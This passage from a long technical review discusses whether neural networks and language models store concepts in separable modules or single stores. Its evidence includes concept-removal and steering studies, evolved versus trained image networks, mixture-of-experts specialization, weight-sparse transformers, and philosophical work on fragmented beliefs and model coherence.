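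The method also found little or no separation where none was expected. One pair of tasks required the same comparison of two stimuli, with and without a delay, and another pair added a cue about which stimuli to ignore. Even with the most favorable settings, the index for these pairs never exceeded about 0.05. In the vision model, shuffling the content and style labels reduced selectivity to about 1. The method also found no double dissociation between pictures of handwritten digits and the digits' identities, which should be impossible to separate because the picture determines the digit.

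These controls make it unlikely that the method produces separations where none exist, but it could still exaggerate real ones. When the researchers varied the sizes of the blocks in the vision model, some maps had condition numbers of around 10,000. Such a map can stretch a tiny difference in the original activations until it determines which images count as neighbors, even if later layers don't use that difference. A rotation can't do this, so the style selectivity of 7.2 found with a rotation is safer evidence than the 16.1 found with a less restricted map.

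### Removing concepts from larger language models

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tried removing concepts from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. To isolate a sentence's syntax, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. To isolate its meaning, they averaged the vectors of its translations into six languages. They then subtracted the part of the sentence's vector that lay along one of these averages.

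Removing the syntax direction cut a classifier's accuracy at naming a sentence's grammatical pattern from 85% to 10%, while the share of sentences with their paraphrase among the three nearest matches rose from 85% to 90%. Removing the meaning direction lowered the paraphrase score to 66% and left the grammar score at 85%. The vectors therefore show a double dissociation, since removing either direction lowered one score without lowering the other. On a broader measure of similarity, though, removing syntax also made paraphrases look less alike. The directions differ from sentence to sentence, so they aren't a fixed part of the network that could be switched off. Acevedo and colleagues didn't test the model's writing.

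More than one subspace may hold the same concept. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) looked for gender and profession in BERT's vectors for short biographies. They measured how well a classifier could identify each concept from the information inside a subspace and from the information outside it. Two methods found different subspaces for gender, and a classifier could identify gender from either one as well as from the full vectors. One method left plenty of information about gender outside its subspace, while the other, designed to erase concepts, left almost none. Removing gender didn't affect how well profession could be identified, but removing profession with the erasure method made gender harder to identify. Whether two concepts look independent can therefore depend on the method and on which concept is removed.

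In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) found similar redundancy in how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters represent the language of a mathematics problem. They removed a ten-dimensional subspace that distinguished 11 languages. In three of the models, this reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained before the removal to between 24% and 36%. A new classifier trained on the edited vectors was still more than 99.7% accurate, so the rest of the vector also carried information about language.

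They then edited the subspace while Qwen2.5-7B was solving problems, on the idea that language-specific activity might interfere with reasoning. The edit that helped accuracy most raised it from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the right language dropped from 99.8% to 80.6%. Editing a single direction did better overall, raising the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language from 62.6% to 64.2%. Removing more of a concept's subspace can therefore make an intervention less selective.

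Features that seem separate can also have overlapping effects. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, looked for sparse-autoencoder features for tense, voice, sentiment and subject matter in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Most features responded to only one concept. They then increased one feature at a time (steering) and measured the effects with a classifier on the final layer. They divided the change in the intended concept by the total change in the others. The average ratios ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the other concepts together changed more than the intended one. However, that total covers seven to nine possible values, each of which may have changed only a little.

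Steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Effects can add up this way even when both features affect the same concept, so this result doesn't show that the features are independent. For example, if one feature raises the score for past tense by 2 and for science by 1, and another raises science by 3, together they raise science by 4. Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers have to measure effects on output before calling two mechanisms independent. Changing how a model is trained may reduce the side effects. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) report in *Superposition Without Interference?* that keeping features almost perpendicular made edits to mathematical concepts more isolated without reducing performance.

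### Dividing a layer into many parts

Saha and colleagues' method separates only two functions at a time, and a model has many more. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide a whole layer into subspaces at once, without choosing the functions in advance. They reason that many properties have only one value at a time. For example, the previous word can't be both "the" and "a". Activations should therefore form tight clusters within a subspace that holds one such property, but spread out over all the combinations of values if the subspace mixes several. Their method rotates the space to bring each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbor within every subspace, and merges subspaces that still carry much information about each other.

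In a toy network with two groups of 20 features, where at most one feature from each group was present at a time, directions overlapped within a group but were perpendicular between groups. Hinton and colleagues' picture would suggest this combination of packing and separation. Huang and Hahn then tested their subspaces on known circuits in GPT-2 Small by replacing the activity in one subspace with activity from a different input. They scored how unevenly the effects were spread across subspaces, from 0 for equal effects to nearly 1 for an effect concentrated in one subspace. Their method averaged 0.71, and the best alternative averaged 0.56. In models with 2 billion parameters, they found separate subspaces for using information from the prompt and for using knowledge learned in training.

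The RAVEL benchmark tests whether a model's facts about one city can be separated, which is a different matter from separating whole skills. *SAEBench* (2025) gives the example of transferring part of the activity for Tokyo to Paris, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. One score measures whether the intended fact changes, and another whether the other facts stay the same. The version in *MIB* (2025) covers a city's continent, country and language. Perfect scores on both measures would show that a model's facts about a city are separable, but also that an edit could make the model say Paris is in Japan while still saying it is in Europe.

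## Comparing networks trained in different ways

Most of the experiments so far searched a trained network for parts. Researchers can also train two networks in different ways, check that they perform about equally well, and compare their internals. If the internals differ, the task alone doesn't determine how a network arranges its concepts.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the center, and outputs the pixel's color. Running a network on every pixel produces the whole image, which is a complete record of the network's behavior because the network has no other inputs. Plotting a hidden neuron's activation for every pixel also gives a picture of that neuron's behavior.

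The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents. The software then made random changes to the networks that generated them, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Visitors could arrive at the skull without aiming for it. To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues rearranged the first into ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and used gradient descent to train it to reproduce the skull. The two networks produce images that look identical.

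In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the 12 layers before the output contain irregular patches, and the two sides match only in the final image.

A network that draws a skull can make it symmetric by using a neuron that computes *e*^(−*x*²), where *x* is the horizontal position relative to the center line. The neuron's activation is 0.78 at both *x* = −0.5 and *x* = 0.5. If later neurons get their left-right information only from this one, everything they draw is symmetric, and changing one of their weights changes both sides of the skull together. A network could draw the same skull with separate neurons for the left and right eyes, but then changing one eye would not change the other.

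Kumar and colleagues call duplicated mechanisms of this kind fractured and a single, reused mechanism unified. They call functions entangled if changing one also changes another that should be independent, and factored if they can change separately. A network can be fractured without being entangled. For example, the network that Csordás and colleagues trained to add two pairs of numbers learned addition twice, but removing one copy left the other working perfectly.

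To test for these properties, Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the evolved network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, and most changes preserved the symmetry. In the trained network, every weight they varied produced meaningless distortions. They hypothesize that training toward a single fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, possibly in large language models too.

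### Objections to the comparison

Single neurons and weights may be the wrong places to look, as they were in the two-neuron example. Kumar and colleagues also examined the combinations of neurons that vary most, and moved many weights at once in random directions. The trained network's skull still lost its shape, while the evolved network's skull still changed in meaningful ways. Neither check is as thorough a search for separable directions as Saha and colleagues' method, so both could have missed some order. The weight test also favors the evolved network, because Picbreeder's visitors bred from images they liked, and networks whose random changes produced recognizable variations were more likely to have descendants.

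The biggest objection is that each network produces only one image. The loss measures errors in pixels, so a patchwork that gets every pixel right scores as well as a symmetric design. A language model has to use addition in many contexts, which makes training more likely to favor a shared mechanism. Kumar and colleagues call their setting a toy domain, and they don't claim that Picbreeder is a better way to train networks. They suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then many more, to see whether it eventually learns that skulls are symmetric, though more examples might just produce more patchwork with a lower loss.

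The comparison also doesn't show what caused the result, because the two networks differ in several ways. The evolved network grew from a small one, people guided its changes, and its ancestors' images were symmetric long before any of them looked like a skull. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which the same evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce a given Picbreeder image. It needed more neurons and connections than the original network, so having a fixed target may matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

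Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a 2020 language model, how many things someone with 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers has. It answered 9 in all three trials, but when the items were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. They conclude that GPT-3 used different procedures for stationery and animals. Another explanation is that it had one adding mechanism that sometimes received the wrong numbers, and its answers alone can't distinguish the two. GPT-4 got both questions right, but it could also have either one mechanism or several that agree.

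Looking inside a model also doesn't always show whether its representation of a concept is fractured. Kumar and colleagues cite the rough estimate Claude 3.5 Haiku makes when adding 36 and 59 as a sign of fracture, but the model reuses its feature for the last digit in tables and citations. Whether addition counts as fractured depends on what one regards as a single concept, because the model has more than one partial method for addition and at least one of them works across very different contexts.

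### Training networks toward regular patterns

A group that included two of the skull paper's researchers later reported a way to get more orderly networks from gradient descent. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second network, a "unified factored organizer" or UFO, alongside the main one. The organizer compresses a list of the main network's activations to as few as two numbers and tries to rebuild the list from them. The main network then minimizes

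*L* = *L*_task + *λ* · average of (*r̂* − *r*)²

Here *r* is an activation after rescaling, *r̂* is the organizer's reconstruction of it, and *λ* sets how heavily regularity is weighted relative to accuracy. The rescaling keeps the main network from reducing the reconstruction error by shrinking its activations. The organizer trains only on the activations it already reconstructs best, because training on all of them would make it adapt to irregular patterns instead of discouraging them.

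Sheppard and colleagues first trained networks to draw a butterfly from Picbreeder. In the successful runs, individual neurons produced patterns that were simpler and more often symmetric than with ordinary training, but the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Success also depended on the random starting weights. In one network they show, many neurons had redundant patterns, so regular patterns don't guarantee that a network represents each thing only once.

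Their second test used division modulo 97, in which *x*/*y* is the number that leaves a remainder of *x* when multiplied by *y* and divided by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 49 × 2 is 98. They trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems. In a typical run, it memorized that half within 1,000 steps but took tens of thousands more to solve the other half, a delay researchers call grokking. The table gives the median number of steps to 99% accuracy on the unseen half when the organizer worked on attention weights. All these runs also used weight decay, a standard technique that steadily shrinks weights.

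| Organizer | Compressing one attention link across all problems | Compressing a layer's attention for one problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98,000 | 98,000 |
| Random and never trained | Only 1 of 8 runs succeeded | 33,000 |
| Trained on all activity | 38,000 | 41,000 |
| Trained on the most regular activity | 8,000 | 13,000 |

The best organizer made grokking about 12 times faster. Without weight decay, the speedup was 114 times, from 1.255 million steps to 11,000, but two of the eight runs with the organizer never succeeded. These speedups are in training steps and exclude the extra computation the organizer needs. Faster grokking also doesn't show that the network has fewer copies of a concept, and nobody counted the copies. The current designs assume that each input position always has the same role, as in "*x* / *y* =", so they would need changes to work on ordinary text.

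Sheppard and colleagues consider the evidence on language models mixed. Some models arrange numbers, colors and days of the week along smooth curves, which looks orderly. The researchers suggest that models may represent well-covered subjects in a unified way and rarer ones in fragments.

### How a mixture of experts chooses its parts

Han and colleagues found groups of specialized neurons in language models that nobody had designed to contain them. Other researchers build a model out of separate parts from the start. The most common design is the mixture of experts, which replaces each layer's feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts. A router gives every expert a score for the current token's vector *x* and converts the scores into probabilities *pᵢ* that add up to 1. Only the *k* experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer's output is

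*y* = Σ *pᵢEᵢ*(*x*), summed over those *k* experts

where *Eᵢ*(*x*) is the output of expert *i*. With four experts, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and *k* = 2, the output is 0.5 *E*₁(*x*) + 0.3 *E*₂(*x*), and the other two experts do no work. (Some models rescale the chosen probabilities to add up to 1.) The router chooses again for every token and at every layer.

Without a constraint, a router might send nearly all tokens to a few experts, so training usually adds a load-balancing penalty, *n* Σ *fᵢPᵢ*, where *n* is the number of experts, *fᵢ* is the share of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *Pᵢ* is the average probability the router assigns to it. If each token goes to one expert, the penalty is 1 when all experts get equal use and *n* when the router sends every token to the same expert with probability 1. Nothing in this procedure requires an expert to specialize in chemistry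 or grammar. Engineers adopted the design because it lets a model store many parameters while using only a small fraction of them on each token.

### What the experts specialize in

Researchers have disagreed about whether experts handle broad subjects, such as biology, or surface details, such as punctuation. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that most do something in between. They found the passages where an expert changed the running sum most, and had a language model describe what the expert does. One expert in the model OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. Another completes chemical names after endings such as "-amine", and a third continues patents and legal documents. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Given the descriptions, a model could usually tell passages that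 activated an expert from those that activated others.

To test the descriptions further, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. For an expert on idioms, they might use "We need to address the elephant in the room" and measure how much the expert's output at "the" favors "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight that contributed most. But OLMoE uses only eight of its 64 experts for each token, so this shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router skipped the expert 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% for random routing. The test therefore supports the descriptions of when experts are active, but it doesn't show what would fail if someone disabled them.

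Herbst and colleagues also measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers, experts looked much more specialized when the vocabulary was divided into 5,000 narrow groups rather than 10 broad ones. The researchers take this as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks, but some of the increase is automatic, because splitting a group can raise the measured difference but can't lower it. In another 2026 paper, Xi Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that routing reflects the geometry of the activation vectors and not necessarily expertise in a subject.

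The neurons inside experts seem less mixed than those in ordinary models, which use every feed-forward neuron for every token. Herbst and colleagues trained classifiers to detect 58 concepts from a few neurons in each of 12 models. Classifiers for mixture-of-experts models often did nearly as well with one neuron as with 64, while those for ordinary models did much worse with one. The difference was largest in models that use the smallest share of their experts at once, as Elhage and colleagues' theory predicts. The comparison somewhat favors the experts, because each classifier was given only tokens that the router had already sent to its expert, and the router may have done part of the sorting.

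### Making a document share its experts

If experts formed modules for subjects, a model should still be able to answer mathematics questions with only its mathematics experts. Standard models can't do this well, because the router sends the tokens in a mathematics question to experts all over the model. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) changes the training to make this possible. It averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens in a document and chooses the *d* experts with the highest averages as the document's pool. The router can then send the document's tokens only to experts in that pool. Different documents can have different pools, and the training uses no subject labels.

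EMO has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts in each layer. One expert is always on, and the router chooses eight others for each token. Wang and colleagues vary the pool size *d* at random between documents, because a model trained with one pool size worked poorly with others. They also had to balance the load over many documents at a time, so that each document can use a small pool while the whole collection uses every expert. The usual method balances over only a few documents, which tends to spread each document's tokens over many experts.

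To test the result, they kept only the experts that the router used most for a subject. On examination questions grouped by subject, keeping a quarter of the experts lowered EMO's score by about 1 percentage point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 3. A standard model trained on the same data lost about 10 and 15 points in the same two tests. With all their experts, both models score about 42% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%, so a loss of 15 points brings the standard model close to guessing.

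The price in overall performance was small:

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice benchmarks | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five benchmarks with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe the two models as matched, although EMO is slightly behind on four of the five rows. When they grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, EMO's groups corresponded to subjects such as health or US politics, while the standard model's groups were closer to parts of speech.

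These experiments show that a small set of experts is enough to handle a subject. A test for double dissociation would instead remove that set and keep the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off experts for gambling or dangerous biology as a future use.

The shared pools could also encourage fracturing. Documents on finance and physics both need arithmetic, and if their pools don't overlap, each pool may have to learn some of it separately. Kumar and colleagues raised this possibility for mixtures of experts in general, but thought such models might equally be less entangled. EMO's attention heads and its always-active expert serve all documents, so the model could store common skills there.

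### Four experts modeled on the brain

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) chose their modules in advance. They made four copies of every layer in small pretrained language models, including the attention heads. The copies became experts for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, modeled on four networks in the human brain. At each layer, a router sends every token to one of the four experts.

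The experts start as identical copies with nothing to make them specialize, so the training first makes them different. AlKhamissi and colleagues collected 3,055 worked answers to reasoning problems and had GPT-4o assign each sentence to an expert. They trained each expert on the sentences assigned to it, then trained the router to make similar assignments. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without assigning any experts. The experts stayed largely specialized, even though this last stage made up most of the training.

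Removing the logic expert caused a large drop on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly improved the scores. Removing the language expert caused large drops on every benchmark, whereas Han and colleagues found that disabling language neurons barely affected reasoning. The language expert handles many tokens in the early layers whatever the subject, so even if its label is right, removing it cuts off information that the other experts depend on.

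The specialization didn't lower performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared their models with ordinary ones and with four-expert models that had the same training data but no assigned roles. Their models matched or beat the four-expert models. The gain was significant with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, but only on some benchmarks with one of 3 billion. They haven't shown that the method works in larger models. Each token passes through only one of the four copies of a layer, but the model has to store them all.

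### Transformers with most of their weights removed

A network without experts can also have separation built in. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated functions.

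For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with the rest of the model fixed at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with the same loss. Disabling a circuit while the rest of the model kept running severely impaired performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

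One task was to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. An early neuron is active for either mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The task uses nine of these components' 41 connections to the rest of the model. The others may serve different tasks, so even this small circuit isn't necessarily a separate module.

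Gao and colleagues predicted another model's mistakes by understanding its circuit. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. In a long list the average becomes too weak, so the model closes a nested list with one bracket instead of two. It uses the same compact mechanism for short and long nested lists, but closes only the short ones correctly. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake.

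Weight sparsity requires much more additional computation than experts do. Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They haven't been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and in harder tasks some concepts are still spread over several neurons that also have other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

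### The missing consistency tests

None of the studies of UFOs, experts, EMO, the Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners or weight-sparse transformers measured how consistent the models' answers were. Their benchmarks mainly measure accuracy, which can be the same for a model that repeats its mistakes and one that contradicts itself. AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared their models' choices with people's in psychology experiments, but a model can choose much as people do without being consistent.

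Sheppard and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dong and co-workers in which GPT-5 became 18.3% worse at following instructions after changes to the prompts that didn't affect their meaning. That result doesn't compare models with different internal structures, so it can't show whether modules would help. EMO would allow a better test because Wang and colleagues released it with a standard model that has the same architecture and training data. Asking both models the same reworded questions would show whether the shared pools make answers more or less consistent.

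## What would keep a network's answers consistent

Modules are supposed to prevent contradictions by making a network answer every question about a concept from the same information. If a network keeps everything it has learned about bananas in one place, every question about bananas has to draw on that place, whatever the wording, so the answers should agree.

This argument depends on two premises, and the second is easy to overlook when we talk about "modules". First, functions must be separate, so that processing grammar or cookery doesn't disturb what the network has stored about bananas. Second, each concept or fact must have only one store, meaning one mechanism that supplies the answer, even if it involves many neurons. An ablation experiment can confirm that functions are separate without showing that each has a single store. Csordás and colleagues' networks had two separable copies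 of addition, and nothing forced the copies to give the same sum.

### Four possible arrangements

Functions can be separate or mixed, and a fact can have one store or several. Each combination predicts a different pattern of contradictions.

| | One store for each fact | Several stores for the same fact |
|---|---|---|
| Separate functions | Neither rewording nor unrelated text in the prompt changes the answer. A mistake appears under every wording. | Each wording gets a steady answer, but two wordings can get different ones. |
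| Mixed functions | Rewordings mostly agree, but unrelated text can change the answer to all of them. | Answers can vary with both the wording and unrelated text. |

Distributed storage is therefore compatible with consistent answers. If all later layers read a concept along the same direction, they get the same value, however many neurons the concept shares with others. Separating functions adds protection against interference. A network with one store but mixed functions might correctly answer a question about bananas when it is asked alone, but get it wrong after a paragraph about customs law.

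The arrangements should also respond differently to damage. Disabling a fact's only store should make the network get that fact wrong however the question is worded, and if functions are mixed, its recall of other facts should get worse too. If the fact has several stores, disabling one should affect the network's answers to only some wordings.

Even the best arrangement in the table doesn't guarantee consistency between linked facts. Suppose a network has one store for each of three statements: a museum is in Lyon, Lyon is in France, and the museum is in Belgium. It could give the same answer to every rewording of each question and still contradict itself. To avoid this, something has to combine the three statements, either during training or while the network is answering.

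### Two stores or one

Suppose a network answers many yes/no questions, each asked in two wordings, and draws on a separate store for each wording. If each store is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the two answers disagree when exactly one store is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time.

In another network, both wordings draw on the same store, which is also right 90% of the time. Each wording reaches the store by its own route, and each route reverses the answer 2% of the time. The two answers disagree only when exactly one route reverses the answer, which happens 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.9% of the time. But in 0.1 × 0.98² = 9.6% of cases, both answers are wrong because the store is wrong and neither route reverses its answer.

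| | Two independent stores | One store, two routes |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 81% | 86.4% |
| Answers disagree | 18% | 3.9% |
| Both answers wrong | 1% | 9.6% |

The network with one store contradicts itself about a fifth as often as the network with two independent stores, although each of its answers is slightly less accurate (88.4% against 90%). Agreement between its answers is also weaker evidence that they are right. Two matching answers are right 98.8% of the time when they come from independent stores, but only 90% of the time when they come from the single store, which is no better than the accuracy of the store itself.

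Two real stores would probably share some errors, because a mistake common in the training text could end up in both. If the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if both stores are always wrong about the same things, they disagree 18% × (1 − *ρ*) of the time. At *ρ* = 0.78, that is about 4%, almost the same as for the single store. We therefore can't tell how many stores a model has from how often it contradicts itself.

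### Modules that can't use other knowledge

In Fodor's philosophy of mind, modules can produce conflicting answers because they are encapsulated, which means they can't use what the rest of the mind knows. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) compares a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the standard example, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. Someone who measures the lines learns that they are equal, but they still look unequal. That person then has two conflicting answers to one question, because the visual system can't use the measurement.

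Fodor thought this arrangement was useful because an animal that saw what it expected or hoped to see would not survive long. But he thought reasoning can't work this way, because any belief may turn out to bear on any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example that botany could, in principle, constrain astronomy. A system limited to its own database would miss such a connection, just as a store that held only the museum's country would miss a conflict with the museum's city.

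Experience may still shape a module that current knowledge can't correct. According to the encyclopedia, adults in some societies, such as hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari, are nearly immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion. The difference seems to arise during childhood, and it doesn't show that adults can dispel the illusion by knowing that the lines are equal. Similarly, further training might correct a network's mistake even if no prompt could.

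The ablation studies of language models didn't test for encapsulation. A group of neurons that serves one function may still receive information from all the earlier layers through the running sum. But information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so an early layer can't use a conflicting result from a later layer until the model has written something that reflects it. The transformer architecture therefore makes a model partly encapsulated, whether or not it contains modules.

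### Beliefs in fragments

People can also hold conflicting beliefs without any illusion. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalls once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He suggests that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which he used in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street's direction, another contained the belief about the railroad's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. No fragment contained all three, so the conflict never came up.

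In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so someone who reasoned from all three beliefs at once could prove anything. Keeping the beliefs in separate fragments prevents this, but it also lets the conflict persist. Once Lewis brought the fragments together, Lewis revised the beliefs and concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes Lewis as having two consistent maps rather than a single inconsistent one. On one map, the street and the railroad both run east–west, and on the other, both run north–south. Someone with a single contradictory map might choose directions at random or give up. Egan's Lewis acts sensibly in each place, but he points a different way for north on Nassau Street than he does on the train. This matches the table's prediction for separate functions with several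 stores.

The example also shows how fragments can help. If Lewis had had only the east–west map, his beliefs would have been consistent but wrong, and no conflict would have revealed the mistake. Egan's earlier paper, *Seeing and believing* (2008), questions the common assumption that people would be more rational if their beliefs weren't fragmented.

It is often unclear whether a person has two stores of information or one that is hard to access. Egan imagines Lucille, who can't answer when asked to name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but immediately says yes when asked whether the name is Gretl. Both questions require the same information. Lucille might have two stores, only one of which contains the name, or a single store from which she can retrieve the name only when asked the yes/no question.

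Egan also warns that fragments explain nothing if they are cut too finely. A theorist who adds a fragment whenever two answers differ can fit any behavior, but only redescribes it. Norby goes further in *Against fragmentation*, arguing that the term "fragment" doesn't refer to anything psychological in the cases where philosophers commonly use it. The same objection applies to inferring separate stores from a language model's conflicting answers. But researchers can look inside a language model for separate mechanisms, which a philosopher can't do with Lucille.

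### Should language models be coherent?

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that whether a language model's contradictions are failures of reasoning depends on how it was trained. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from many sources that contradict one another, so if it reproduces their contradictions, it has done what it was trained to do. Hofweber and colleagues call a model with only this training arational, meaning that standards of rationality don't apply to it. A model further trained to be truthful can be irrational if it contradicts itself, because two contradictory statements can't both be true.

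To extend this to degrees of belief, they define a model's credence in a statement by asking "Is it the case that…?" and comparing the probabilities of the possible replies:

credence = *P*(assent) / (*P*(assent) + *P*(dissent))

If a model gives a total probability of 60% to replies such as "yes" and 20% to replies such as "no", its credence in the statement is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Its credence in the negation should then be 0.25. If it is 0.40 instead, the two credences add up to 1.15 rather than 1.

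James Joyce proved in 1998 that if a set of credences breaks the rules of probability, another set is more accurate no matter which statements are true. One way to measure inaccuracy is to square the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one) and add the results. Credences of 0.75 in a statement and 0.40 in its negation give a total of 0.223 if the statement is true and 0.923 if it is false. Lowering both by 0.075, so that they add up to 1, reduces the totals to 0.211 and 0.911.

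Most chatbots have been both pretrained and trained for truthfulness, so a contradiction in their answers could mean either that the truthfulness training failed or that pretraining worked and the model is reproducing inconsistencies in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues report on a companion study in which researchers trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text, which let them control how incoherent the text was. The model's probabilities tracked that incoherence. Some contradictions may therefore come from the training text rather than from how the model stores information.

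Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, instead use coherence to help decide when something inside a model deserves to be called a belief. They propose four conditions that it should meet to a reasonable degree. It should be accurate on questions the model ought to be able to answer, coherent when someone rewords or negates a statement, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output. On this view, incoherence is more a reason to doubt that a model has beliefs than a fault in its beliefs.

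Herrmann and Levinstein also explain why coherence isn't enough to show that a pattern of activity represents what the model treats as true. A pattern that tracked what most Westerners believe could be coherent too. Accuracy isn't enough either. In earlier work, they examined classifiers that identified true statements from a model's activations. The classifiers were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40–60% accurate once the dataset included negated statements, even after some training on negations.

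Uniformity comes closest to the idea of a single store. It requires that researchers can read truth the same way whether a statement is about cities or numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against it from Marks and Tegmark, who found in 2023 that the direction for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. If a model marks truth differently for a statement and its negation, later layers must reconcile the two, or the model may treat both as true.

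### One quantity behind sixteen answers

Two conflicting answers might also come from the same internal estimate, read in different ways. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this idea on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged three kinds of cases, with 500 of each: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

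They gave each model 16 prompts about every case, asking for a probability in one, a choice from five levels of likelihood in two, and a decision in the other 13. Twelve of the decision prompts came in matched sets of three. In the first prompt of one set, they told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%. In the second, they offered a bet that would gain two points if the patient had the disease and lose one if not. In the third, they told the model that missing a sick patient was twice as bad as screening a healthy one. If *z* is the probability of disease, the bet has an expected gain of 2*z* − (1 − *z*), which is positive when *z* is above one third. The third prompt implies the same cutoff, so a model that followed the instructions perfectly would make the same decision all three times.

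Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number *z* for each case could explain all 16 answers. For each decision prompt, they assumed that the probability of a yes, *P*, depends on *z* as follows:

log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *α* + *β* · log[*z*/(1 − *z*)]

The constants *α* and *β* can differ between prompts, but *β* must be positive, so a higher *z* always makes a yes more likely. The researchers estimated the constants from one group of cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from a model's three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

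For highly capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. In the best models, the stated probability alone had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

The matched prompts show how a model can give inconsistent answers from the same estimate by applying a different cutoff to each question. Suppose a model's *z* for a patient is 0.4. If it screens patients above 0.33 but accepts the equivalent bet only above 0.5, it will recommend screening and decline the bet. Smolin and Wilder found many differences of this kind in weaker models, which often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet. These framing effects were largely absent in the most capable models. Among the three models whose cutoffs they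 plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed values, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B.

With cutoffs of 0.33 and 0.5, a model contradicts itself mainly when *z* lies between them, whereas two independent stores could disagree about any case, even one where both give confident answers. Smolin and Wilder also tried describing each case with two numbers instead of one. This should have improved the predictions if different prompts drew on unrelated estimates, but it made no detectable difference.

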